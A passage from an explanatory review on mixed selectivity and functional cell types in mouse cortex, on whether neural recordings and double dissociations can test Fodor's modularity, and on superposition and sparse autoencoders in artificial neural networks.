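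A mouse in this task sees a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turns a small wheel to move it to the centre. It gets water if it turns the wheel the right way. The patch is sometimes very faint or invisible. For long runs of trials it appears on one side 80 per cent of the time, so a mouse that has noticed this can make a good guess. The consortium examined this ability in a companion study of prior expectations. The map showed that responses to the patch began in the usual visual areas, while activity related to movement appeared almost everywhere.

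A signal can be widespread whether or not the neurons that carry it form types. In a November 2024 preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues looked for types among 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. *Nature* published the final version in July 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*.

The researchers described each neuron's selectivity with eight numbers, one for each of these variables:

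- the side on which the patch was more likely to appear
- the side on which it did appear
- its contrast
- the mouse's choice
- whether the mouse got water
- the speed of the wheel
- movement of the whiskers
- licking

To get these numbers, they fitted a model that predicted a neuron's firing in each hundredth of a second as the sum of the eight variables' effects. Each effect could grow or fade during the trial. They then added up each variable's effect over the whole trial to get the neuron's selectivity for that variable.

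The researchers then used a clustering program to look for between three and 20 groups of neurons in each region. They compared the silhouette score of the resulting clusters with scores from 100 random datasets that had the same average and elongation. If nearly all of a cluster's score came from neurons recorded in one session, they removed those neurons and started again, because a quirk of one mouse or recording could otherwise look like a functional type.

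Only three regions passed the test for clustering: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that handles touch on the forelimbs. Other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex did not pass, so clustering was confined to some of the primary sensory areas. Clustering also weakened along a ranking of regions from sensory to cognitive, which other researchers had derived from the connections between regions (correlation −0.63).

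The model adds up separate effects, so it would poorly fit a neuron that responds only to a particular combination of variables. Posani and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using each neuron's average firing rate in 16 combinations of conditions, a method that does not assume the effects add. The correlation with the ranking was almost the same, at −0.62.

Even in the three categorical areas, the neurons do not look like specialists. In the primary visual cortex, the variables that contributed most to the clusters were the side where the patch was likely to appear, whisker movement, contrast and choice. Of these, only contrast is an obvious thing for a visual neuron to encode. The clusters also overlapped. Posani and colleagues suggest that the groups come from the different signals that reach these areas, and that later areas mix those signals.

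The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* presents the result as evidence that most neurons are generalists. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, says there that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions. These claims go a little beyond the clustering test, which measures whether neurons form groups, not how many variables each one responds to. Response profiles can vary continuously even if some neurons respond almost entirely to licking, as long as other neurons have intermediate profiles. The test supports the claim that most regions have no sharp boundaries between kinds of neuron, at least in this task.

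### Groups that return at a larger scale

Posani and colleagues then pooled neurons from connected regions that had shown no clustering individually, and ran the same test on these larger sets. Some of the sets did show clustering. The somatomotor set, which handles touch and movement, scored about 7 standard deviations above the average for random data, and the medial set, which lies towards the midline of the brain, scored about 5 above. The prefrontal and lateral sets showed no significant clustering, but all the unclustered regions of the cortex did when pooled together.

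In the same data, regions that were more strongly connected to each other also had more similar average selectivity. Posani (2026), in *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, calls selectivity categorical at the scale of the whole cortex but rarely so within a region. In the Zuckerman Institute's article, Posani compares this to a map of how people vote, which has clear clusters from a distance and a mixture of opinions in any one place.

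The groups reappeared when regions were pooled, which makes it less likely that the test cannot detect them. But pooling also increases the number of neurons, which makes any departure from a single cloud easier to detect, so comparing one region with a pool of several is not quite fair. The larger sample cannot be the whole explanation, since pooling did not reveal groups in the prefrontal set.

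The finding is also more compatible with specialised regions than the phrase "jacks-of-all-trades" suggests. A region passes the test only if its neurons divide into several groups. If every neuron in a region did the same job, with small variations, their profiles would form a single cloud and the region would fail. The monkey face patch where Tsao and colleagues found nearly all the neurons to be face-selective might fail for this reason. Its neurons would form a distinct group only if an experimenter pooled them with neurons from other regions, as happened in the mouse data.

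The result therefore depends partly on where anatomists draw the borders between regions. If they draw a border between two types within a region, each half will seem to have no types, while if they merge two regions with different specialities, types will appear. The mouse study sensibly used a standard atlas, but another atlas could give a different result for the same neurons.

### How types limit the code

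Functional types matter to the theory of mixed selectivity because they can limit dimensionality. If an area had four types and the neurons within each type were identical, a million neurons would act like four very reliable ones. Real neurons of the same type vary, so Posani and colleagues calculated how much this variation affects dimensionality.

They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which depends on how evenly the variation in activity is spread across directions. If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the ratio is 4. If one direction accounts for 97 per cent and three others for 1 per cent each, the ratio is about 1.1. The formula for its maximum is

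PR<sub>max</sub> = *MK* / (1 + *M* + *K*), where *K* = *k*(1 + *σ*²)².

Here *M* is the number of conditions, *k* is the number of types, and *σ*² is the variation peculiar to each neuron, relative to the variation it shares with its type. The formula assumes that the types' profiles have no special relation to one another.

With 16 conditions and four types of identical neurons, *σ*² is 0 and *K* is 4, so the maximum number of dimensions is 64/21, or about 3. If each neuron in these four types has as much individual variation as shared variation, *σ*² is 1 and *K* is 16, and the maximum more than doubles to 256/33, or nearly 8.

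To compare the formula with the recordings, the researchers needed to know how many conditions each region distinguished. They started with 16 combinations of the patch's side, its contrast, the side where it was likely to appear and whisker movement, and merged any that a linear readout could not tell apart. The number left ranged from five in the nose area of the somatosensory cortex to all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. Across regions, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured ratios (0.72) and were about the same size.

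The participation ratio was lower in regions with more clustering, as the theory predicts. Shattering dimensionality is here the share of divisions of the conditions that a linear readout could make with reasonable accuracy. It was still above 90 per cent of its maximum in almost every region, including the clustered ones, so the loose groups in the sensory areas hardly restricted what a readout could do. This weakens one argument for expecting category-free populations, since a brain could apparently have some functional types and keep nearly all the flexibility that Rigotti and colleagues emphasised.

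Anne Churchland, who worked on Raposo's experiment and helped to produce the mouse recordings, suggests a simpler reason for the lack of types. She told The Transmitter that a brain is easier to organise if its connections don't have to reach precise targets. On this view, the cortex may lack types for this reason, whether or not it needs the extra dimensions.

### Faint signals and a simple task

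The model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in firing on average. Even a perfect model could not explain all of it, because spikes are partly random. But the low figure still means that many of the selectivity estimates are noisy, and noise blurs the boundaries between types. If signals are weaker or less tied to the task in cognitive regions than in sensory ones, noise alone could produce some of the decline in clustering.

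Posani and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by excluding neurons that the eight variables did little to explain. They kept a neuron only if the variables improved the model by at least 1.5 percentage points over a prediction that ignored them, and they report similar results with other thresholds. They also required at least 50 remaining neurons per region. Only about 20 of the 43 regions had enough, so the result is an extrapolation for the others.

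Only one of those 20 or so regions, the ventrolateral one, belongs to the orbitofrontal cortex, where Hirokawa and Onken found types. That region did not pass the test. But the mice did not have to compare different rewards, because every correct response earned water. If the orbitofrontal cortex has separate types for the values of different options, this task would barely have engaged them. The mouse study is therefore weak evidence against the findings in that area.

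Some of the apparent mixing may also come from behaviour. In the mouse task, the mouse's choice usually matches the side of the patch, because trained mice make few mistakes when the patch is easy to see or appears on the expected side. A neuron that tracks only the patch can therefore appear to track the choice too. *INTENSE* (2026), which introduces a method for analysing optical recordings of neural activity, attributes about 40 per cent of apparent mixed selectivity in the hippocampus to such correlations. These correlations probably exaggerate mixing more than they hide types, because they would distort the profiles of similar neurons in similar ways.

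The most serious limitation is that the mice did one simple task, often after extensive training. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, suggest that such training may encourage mixing. An animal that has seen the same few kinds of trial thousands of times can treat each trial as a repeat of an earlier one, so it does not need to keep the variables separate. Alexis Dubreuil, Adrian Valente and colleagues (2022) found that recurrent artificial networks could learn simple tasks without distinct groups of units but needed such groups for more complex tasks.

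Posani and colleagues accept that testing animals on several complex tasks might reveal more clustering. The groups that Osako and colleagues found in mice comparing tones fit this suggestion but do not confirm it, because that experiment also used different statistics. A better test would be to record the same region while the same animals did both a simple task and a demanding one, and apply the same clustering method to both sets of recordings.

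### Cell types and human neurons

Neurons differ in their genes, shapes and connections, so it would be surprising if none of these differences affected their responses. The probes used for the mouse map record electrical activity and do not reveal which genes a cell uses. The map's lack of functional types may therefore mean that none exist, or that the analysis mixed together cells that a biologist could have separated first.

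Some evidence suggests that the biological types are blurred. Stéphane Bugeon and colleagues (2022) measured the activity of 72 genes in neurons of the mouse visual cortex and found that a neuron's position along a continuous genetic scale predicted how its activity changed with the animal's state. But the neurons that Hirokawa and colleagues traced from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum did have a distinctive function. Sorting neurons by where they send their signals may be more informative than sorting them by their genes, though one experiment is not enough to establish this.

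There is little evidence from primates. Meenakshi Khosla, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (2024) looked for preferred response profiles in human brain scans and in recordings from monkeys. According to Posani and colleagues, these profiles recurred across individuals when large stretches of sensory cortex were analysed, but a preliminary analysis did not find the same structure inside regions that prefer one category, such as faces. This resembles the mouse result, but human scans are too coarse to rule out groups of intermingled neurons.

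Fusi's group is working with the neuroscientist Ueli Rutishauser to run similar tests on human neurons, according to the Zuckerman Institute. Such recordings usually come from people with epilepsy whose doctors have implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. People can learn new rules within minutes and switch between them, which would help separate the effects of a simple task from those of long training. But the doctors decide where the electrodes go, and only a few neurons can be recorded in each patient. The researchers will therefore have to combine data from many patients to reach the 50 neurons per region that the mouse study required.

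## Whether brain data can decide if the mind is modular

One argument that the mind has no modules starts from evidence that most cortical neurons respond to several variables and rarely fall into types. A mental module is supposed to handle one kind of information and ignore the rest. Some part of the brain must do its work, so the neurons there should respond only to that kind of information. But neurons in most areas respond to a combination of what an animal sees, its choices, the current rule and its own movements. On this argument, no part of the brain does what a module would do.

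Earl Miller's remark that "the cortex is not modular" could be taken to mean that the mind is not modular either, and related findings have led some psychologists to loosen Fodor's account. Benso, Chiorri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond modular and non-modular states*, point out that complex functions depend on whole circuits, and that a single area can act as a hub for several of them. They think this conflicts with Fodor's requirements that modules have fixed wiring and strict encapsulation. But they still believe in modules and call the evidence from double dissociations undeniable.

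The argument from mixed selectivity against modularity goes wrong because encapsulation limits what information a process uses, not how neurons divide up the work. A module can therefore contain neurons with mixed selectivity, and finding neurons that respond to only one variable does not show that a process is modular. For example, a neuron might respond only to the estimated length of a line, but if the viewer's beliefs could change that estimate, the process producing it would not be encapsulated.

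Mixing matters only when some of the variables come from outside the supposed module, as what an animal expects to happen next might do.

### Which of Fodor's marks neural data can test

Two of Fodor's nine marks, dedicated circuitry and characteristic breakdown, are claims about the brain, so recordings and lesions can test them directly. Electrodes can also measure how fast a process is, and scans of children can show whether it develops in a regular order. A localiser tests domain specificity, at least against a few alternatives. Experimenters can test whether a process is mandatory by checking whether a face still evokes the usual response in someone trying to ignore it.

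Neural data are less useful for testing whether a system has shallow outputs and limited central access. A decoder can show that an area contains certain information, but not whether the rest of the mind can access it. Encapsulation is difficult to test for a similar reason. An electrode can detect a signal from outside the visual system, but it can't show by itself that vision uses that signal.

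This is awkward because encapsulation is the mark that mattered most to Fodor. According to the page references in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, Fodor's book discusses encapsulation for more than 20 pages, but dedicated circuitry and characteristic breakdown for no more than two each.

### Expectations in the early visual system

The most direct neural test of encapsulation is to look inside a sensory system for signals that encapsulation would rule out. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) did this with the International Brain Laboratory's recordings. In the laboratory's task, the side where the striped patch usually appears switches without warning every 20 to 100 trials. When the patch was invisible, the mice still chose correctly 58.7 per cent of the time, so they had learned something about which side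 to expect.

The researchers calculated what an ideal observer would have expected on each trial, given the patches shown so far. They tried to predict this expectation from the neurons' activity between 600 and 100 milliseconds before the next patch appeared. Recordings and expectations both drift slowly, so a decoder can succeed by accident. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 artificial sequences of patches for each session and checked whether the real sequence was easier to decode than at least 95 per cent of them.

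Researchers could decode expectations in 73 of 242 brain regions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. These included the primary visual cortex and, more surprisingly, the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. A stricter analysis that added optical imaging of the cortex left 58 regions, still from every level of processing. The International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) presents the finding as support for the view that the brain is a prediction machine.

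A mouse that expects a patch on the left might lean or look that way, and the neurons might be responding to its posture or gaze rather than to the expectation. Findling and colleagues could decode the expectation from video of the animal alone in 65 of 171 sessions. But when they subtracted the part of the expectation that the video predicted, neural activity still predicted the rest. In the two early visual areas, neural activity also predicted what was left after they subtracted the part that eye position could predict.

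So a signal about what is likely to happen does reach the early visual system, but this does not yet show that the signal changes what the mouse sees. Expectation affected the animals' choices most when there was no patch to see, and hardly at all when the patch was at full contrast. Without a visible patch, a mouse can only guess which side to choose, and Fodor never denied that guesses depend on expectations.

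The researchers also found traces of the expectation in 43 regions during the first 100 milliseconds after the patch appeared, early enough that it could in principle affect how the brain processes the patch. But they note that mice sometimes respond that quickly, so some of this activity may reflect a choice already under way. An expectation may also leave sensory information intact. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) gave mice a task with tones in which one choice temporarily earned a larger reward. They could decode the tones from activity in the auditory cortex regardless of which reward the mice expected.

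### Movement signals in visual cortex

Two papers from 2019 had already shown that the visual cortex of mice carries a great deal of non-visual information. Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons there while filming the animals' faces. Even when the mice had nothing to look at, much of the activity followed what they were doing, such as whisking or running. Simon Musall, Anne Churchland and colleagues found that movements unrelated to the task, such as fidgeting, accounted for more of the activity across the cortex than the task did. The widespread movement signals in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* fit these results.

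These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that visual cortex processes only visual information. Whether they count against encapsulation depends on how strictly we define it. Masrour, Nirshberg and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the empirical case against perceptual modularity*, distinguish encapsulation from "cognitive impenetrability". An impenetrable process cannot use what the person believes or wants, whereas a fully encapsulated one cannot use any outside information except input from earlier sensory stages. Movement signals may break the stricter rule, but they don't show that vision uses beliefs or desires. An animal also has a good reason to combine movement signals with vision, since it needs to distinguish its own movement from movement in the world.

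Stringer and colleagues also found that responses to pictures were added to the activity related to behaviour rather than interrupting it. The two signals lay in almost perpendicular directions, so a downstream area could extract the visual signal with little interference from the movement signal, even though the same neurons carried both. If downstream areas do this, vision could be encapsulated within a subspace of an area that is not encapsulated as a whole.

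The effect may also be much weaker in primates. Bharath Talluri, Hendrikje Nienborg and colleagues (2023) filmed macaques while recording from three visual areas. Activity varied with the animals' movements, but mostly because moving changed the image on the retina. The results from mice may therefore not apply to human vision.

### Does belief change what people see?

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, defend encapsulation with evidence from behaviour. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires, emotions or actions change what people see. They argue that none provides compelling evidence for such effects, because the same few mistakes could explain the results.

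Firestone and Scholl based one of their tests on an argument about El Greco. Some people once attributed his elongated figures to an eye defect that made the world look stretched, but his canvas would have looked stretched too, so the two distortions should have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker. The original participants had rated the room's brightness with a number, whereas the new participants matched it to one of several grey patches. If everything looked darker to them, the patches would have too, and the effect should have disappeared. The effect remained, so it must have come from how people answered rather than from how the room looked.

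Other effects had simpler explanations. People wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, but when researchers asked them afterwards what the experiment was about, only those who had guessed its purpose showed the effect. In another study, a Black face looked darker than a White face although their average brightness was the same. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two pictures until most people thought they showed faces of the same race. Even those people judged the blurred Black face to be darker, so differences in shading could produce the effect even when people saw no difference in race.

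These explanations of particular experiments are convincing, but Firestone and Scholl did not retest all 175. Masrour and colleagues agree that many of the findings can be explained away, but they blame the reliance on behavioural experiments. A defender of encapsulation can always say that an effect happened after perception, in the person's judgement; before it, in where the person looked or attended; or within the visual module itself. Ruling out one of these can make another more likely. For example, if an illusion persists when people try to correct it, it is probably not an error of judgement, but it may well be built into the module. Masrour and colleagues therefore think that neuroscience can settle a question that behaviour alone cannot.

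Firestone and Scholl decline to use that evidence. They accept that many connections run from "higher" areas back to visual ones, but point out that nearly every brain region has several functions. The visual cortex also contributes to imagining and remembering, so a signal that arrives there may have nothing to do with seeing. This is a fair warning about the mouse recordings, but as a general rule it would mean that no recording from visual cortex could count against encapsulation.

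### Expectations from inside the module, or through attention

A defender of encapsulation can also accept that the mouse's expectation affects its vision but deny that the expectation comes from outside the visual system. Fodor always allowed that perception has some assumptions of its own, so the visual system might store its own record of where patches have recently appeared.

The recordings give some reason to doubt this. The animals' expectations followed their own choices over about the last five trials, whereas a record kept by the visual system should follow the patches. Mice did worse on invisible patches after a mistake, as they would if the wrong choice had shifted their expectation. Learning from the patches would not have this effect, because a mouse that chooses left and gets no water can tell that the patch was on the right. The expectations decoded from neural activity showed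 the same pattern, even in imaging signals from the primary visual cortex alone. Findling and colleagues also found signs that information about the expectation flowed from higher areas back to that region. The evidence against a visual record is not conclusive, because turning the wheel moves the patch, so a mouse can usually see what it chose.

Attention provides a better defence. Firestone and Scholl compare attending to something with moving one's eyes or switching off a light. Each changes the input to vision, and the effect is the same whatever the reason for doing it. A mouse that expects a patch on the left may simply attend to the left. Findling and colleagues anticipate this and reply that it doesn't matter whether we call the signal a "subjective prior" or an "attentional signal" as long as it behaves like an expectation. That is reasonable for their purposes, but the difference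 is crucial to deciding whether vision is encapsulated.

On this reading, the result from the thalamus may even support Fodor's view. Many defenders of encapsulation think that the visual module starts after the relay stations. If attention strengthens signals from the left side of the screen in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which is one of these stations, the module receives different input but may process it in the usual way.

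Masrour and colleagues object that attention often does more than this. People can attend to a colour or an object as well as a place, and this changes the activity of neurons in visual cortex that respond to that colour or object. A relay station has no neurons for most colours and objects, so the change can't happen there. To strengthen the responses of the right neurons, the visual cortex must receive information about what the person is looking for. This is a strong argument about colours and objects, but it does not apply to the mice. Their expectations concerned only a place, and the lateral geniculate nucleus has a map of places.

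Masrour and colleagues also challenge defenders of encapsulation to say where the visual module is. If it consists of the areas from V1 to V4, signals about tasks and attention enter it from outside. Adding areas brings in more of these signals, and removing areas turns internal feedback into outside influence. A defender could instead define the module by time, as whatever these areas do in the first 100 to 150 milliseconds, before most feedback from higher areas arrives. That process may well be encapsulated, but its results are not yet conscious in the sense of being reportable, which takes about 300 milliseconds on the leading view.

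This makes it hard to believe that all visual processing up to conscious, reportable sight is encapsulated. There could still be a smaller module whose output the rest of the brain can modify before the person becomes aware of it. Masrour and colleagues accept that some other versions of the encapsulation thesis may be true even if the one they attack is false.

### Double dissociations without modules

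The other main neural evidence for mental modules comes from brain damage. Two patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury, seemed to show that the mind handles concrete words like "chair" separately from abstract ones like "truth". CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones.

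In *Double dissociation without modularity*, David Plaut (1995) reproduced this pattern in an artificial network that had no separate parts for the two kinds of word. The work built on models from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993). *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the network learned to turn a word's spelling into a set of features representing its meaning. Feed-forward connections produced a first version of the meaning, and recurrent connections among the features then cleaned it up.

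Concrete words had more features than abstract words. If "chair" activates "has legs", "has a back" and "made of wood", the recurrent connections can use these features to restore a missing "for sitting on", whereas "truth" has fewer features they can use in this way. Concrete words therefore relied more on the recurrent connections, and abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections producing an accurate first version. Damage to the feed-forward connections impaired abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more.

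Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is more about terms than conclusions. The network did have two parts with different jobs, and the lesions revealed them. It would be a mistake to label one part "abstract words" and the other "concrete words". This is a good reply to the version in which each lesion affects one set of connections. But in a later, simpler network, random damage to the feed-forward connections alone left some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones.

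Bullinaria also describes a way to spot some false double dissociations. Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource. After mild damage, one patient scores 90 per cent on task A and 60 per cent on task B. After severe damage, another scores 20 per cent on A and 40 per cent on B. Each patient is better at a different task, but the first scores higher than the second on both, so different severities of the same kind of damage could explain both results. CAV and PW pass this test, because CAV was better than PW at abstract words and worse at concrete ones.

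In small networks, a single unit can also act as a module by accident. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that in larger networks without separate parts, damage usually impaired one kind of item more than another but did not also produce the reverse pattern. But when Bullinaria compared common irregular words with rare regular ones, general damage could produce a genuine double dissociation.

Chance can also produce what looks like a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Something similar may happen with patients. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 people with damage to a tract that connects language areas. Those who were bad at naming pictures tended to be bad at repeating words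 too (correlation 0.73). But one person named 95 per cent of pictures and repeated only 60 per cent of words, while another named 28 per cent of pictures and repeated every word. A researcher who saw only these two might conclude that naming and repetition are separate.

Double dissociations can still be useful, but Chater concludes that researchers must judge each on its merits, together with other evidence, and cannot treat them as a general method for discovering the structure of the mind. Even a perfect double dissociation would not be evidence of encapsulation.

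### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesions on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the Atari video game system's 3,510-transistor chip to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

Removing a transistor usually either made no difference (1,565 cases) or stopped all three games (1,560 cases), but some transistors were necessary for only one game. If removing one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and removing another does the reverse, the pair forms a double dissociation. Yet the chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. Its transistors form simple components, such as circuits that add numbers, and a game stops if it needs the missing component.

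With only three games, such accidents are likely. Suppose a third of all games, chosen at random, need a particular component. The chance that exactly one of three games needs it is 44 per cent. If the researchers had tested 30 games, the chance that only one needed it would have been less than one in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to patients, whose impairments may look specific after three tests but not after 30.

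Jonas and Kording accept that their experiment would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation instead of running whole games. They also think that removing something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about scientists who study computers damaged by hammer blows, the computers with faulty displays turn out to have damaged video cards. Researchers can therefore use lesions to identify real parts if the lesions are the right size and the tests match what the parts do.

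The chip also has little redundancy, which limits the comparison with a brain. Losing one transistor is often fatal, whereas people lose single neurons without noticing. The experiment is a good reason to distrust labels such as "the cheater-detection area" when they come from a few tasks, but a weaker reason to doubt that brains have specialised parts, because the chip has specialised parts too.

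### What would count for or against a mental module

A convincing experiment on encapsulation would have to change what someone believes while keeping visual input and the direction of attention the same. Suppose people look at faint striped patches that always appear in the same place and tilt left or right. Before each block of trials, the experimenter tells them which tilt will be more common, and sometimes announces that this has reversed. The announcement changes their belief at once, before the visual system could have learned from the patches themselves which tilt is now more common.

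People might still attend to the tilt they expect. To separate expectation from attention, the experimenter could announce that most patches will tilt left but pay more for detecting those that tilt right, so that people expect left tilts but attend to right ones. If early visual responses to the same patch then shifted towards the left, attention would be a poor explanation.

The shift would also have to affect perception. Ideally, blocking the feedback to visual cortex would remove both the shift and its effect on what people reported seeing, while leaving them able to tell the tilts apart. Researchers would need to target the activity on which those reports depend, much as Saha and colleagues removed single subspaces from artificial networks. This result would be strong evidence that the process is not encapsulated, but it would be difficult to get because experimenters can rarely record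 from single neurons in human visual cortex, and a monkey that needs months of training might learn the association between cue and tilt within its visual system.

Evidence *for* encapsulation would require more than a failure to find an effect. The researchers would need to show that the announcement changed people's guesses about invisible patches, and that they could decode the belief elsewhere in the brain at the time. Their measurement would also need to be sensitive enough to detect the effect of attention in the same people. If visual responses still stayed the same, the researchers could reasonably conclude that the process has no access to that belief, though it might have access to others.

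Barrett and Kurzban do not require modules to be encapsulated, so neither result would count against their view. Their modules have to be specialised, which is best tested by temporarily silencing the part of the brain proposed as a module and giving people a wide range of tasks, including some that apply the same operation to unrelated material. If silencing a supposed cheater-detection module also made people worse at spotting misprinted cards, the module would be specialised for something other than detecting cheaters.

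## Whether artificial networks mix for the same reason as cortex

Units in artificial networks also often respond to several things. For years, most researchers who study them thought this happened because a network has more things to represent than it has units, so unrelated things must share units. Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce this explanation, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

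A polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated properties of the input. The classic example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, in which one unit responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into units for dogs, and they called this superposition. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that superposition arises in small networks trained on artificial data. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic concluded that single units are the wrong parts to study because so many are polysemantic.

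### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a layer of a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". In the simplest models, each feature has its own direction in the space of the units' activity. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others.

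Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose two units must represent amounts of red, green and blue (*r*, *g* and *b*), using three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. Each unit then responds to more than one colour, because the first unit's activity is *r* − 0.5*g* − 0.5*b* and the second's is 0.87*g* − 0.87*b*.

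A later unit reads a colour back by multiplying the two activities by the two numbers in that colour's direction and adding the results. For red, this gives *r* − 0.5*g* − 0.5*b*. Green and blue each subtract half their strength from the reading for red, an error known as interference. Many networks set negative numbers to zero at each unit, which removes some of the interference.

| Colours present at full strength | Readings for red, green and blue | After negative numbers become zero |
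|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when only one colour is present. With two, they show the right colours at half their strength. With all three, everything cancels, so white gives the same readings as black.

The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each colour appears independently in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more appear together in less than 1 per cent of inputs, but this rises to half if each colour appears in half the inputs.

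How much a network can store this way also depends on how it reads the features back. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that dark red (one third red and nothing else) produces the same activity as salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). But if no more than two of red, green and blue are ever present, every colour produces its own pattern, and a more elaborate decoder could recover the exact amounts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, with two features in one dimension. If one feature raises a unit's activity and the other lowers it, no linear decoder can account for more than half the variation in each feature, but a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare enough.

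Larger layers have room for many directions that are almost perpendicular, so each feature interferes only slightly with the others. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for certain regular arrangements, the number of features that can safely be active at once grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The limit is much higher if the active features are chosen at random rather than in the worst possible combination.

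### Gaining dimensions or saving them

Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity both produce units that respond to several things, but mixed selectivity adds dimensions to a representation, while superposition fits in more features than there are dimensions. The mouse matching a smell to a fruit had only two variables to represent, and its third neuron added a dimension that let a linear readout detect matches. In the colour example, three features share two dimensions, which makes a linear readout work less well.

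Mixed selectivity and superposition also concern different kinds of information. Colour and shape are present in every trial of an experiment, and the brain may need any combination of them, whereas superposition depends on most features being absent most of the time. Mixing can also protect a code against noise, as Johnston and colleagues argued, but superposition makes some patterns of activity harder to tell apart.

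Neuroscientists using their usual test would classify the units in the colour example differently from the mouse's third neuron. The units' activity is a weighted sum of the features, so they have *linear* mixed selectivity, and a statistical term for combinations of colours would show no effect. In Elhage's small networks, the nonlinear step also comes when the network reads the features back. Large networks have a nonlinear step at most of their units, so they could pack features together and combine them in useful ways at the same time.

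Polysemantic units do not prove either theory. Suppose a layer has two units and represents only two features, cat and car. One unit's activity is 0.7 × cat + 0.7 × car, and the other's is 0.7 × cat − 0.7 × car. The first unit responds to both cats and cars, like the one in InceptionV1. But the features' directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and mixing them adds no dimensions to the layer. The features are simply rotated relative to the units, as in some of the networks in which Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces.

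*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three alternatives to superposition. One is rotation, and another is that the network represents some features as something other than directions. To show that a layer uses superposition, a researcher therefore has to identify its features, then show that their directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover them. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires both the overlap and the recovery.

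### Unpacking a network with a second network

Researchers usually identify features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of one layer of the network being studied. It typically has many more units than that layer. For each input, it has to reproduce the layer's activity by adding up a few directions from a large set it has learned. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

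In the colour example, the autoencoder's only input would be pairs of numbers, the activities of the two units. If the colours rarely appeared together, most pairs would lie along one of three lines. An autoencoder with three hidden units could reproduce nearly all the pairs by using one unit for each line, and would therefore recover red, green and blue without colour labels.

Real networks are harder to study, because nobody knows beforehand what their features are. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. They also warn that a candidate feature may have a convincing description even if the network never uses it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations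 even of untrained networks with random weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list further problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, including features that split into several and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different starting point.

Shi and colleagues describe successful uses of autoencoders in detecting concepts and steering models, but these failures weaken one argument for superposition. An autoencoder with 50,000 units may well find 50,000 directions in a layer with 5,000 dimensions, but because a researcher chose the number of units, the count is weak evidence that the layer itself represents 50,000 features.

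### Does superposition occur in large models?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues think there is ample evidence that it does. They cite research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words. The embedding for "tie" is roughly a sum of several directions, the most important of which lie near words for clothing and for the results of competitions. This is good evidence that meanings can be added together, but it does not show that there are more meanings than dimensions.

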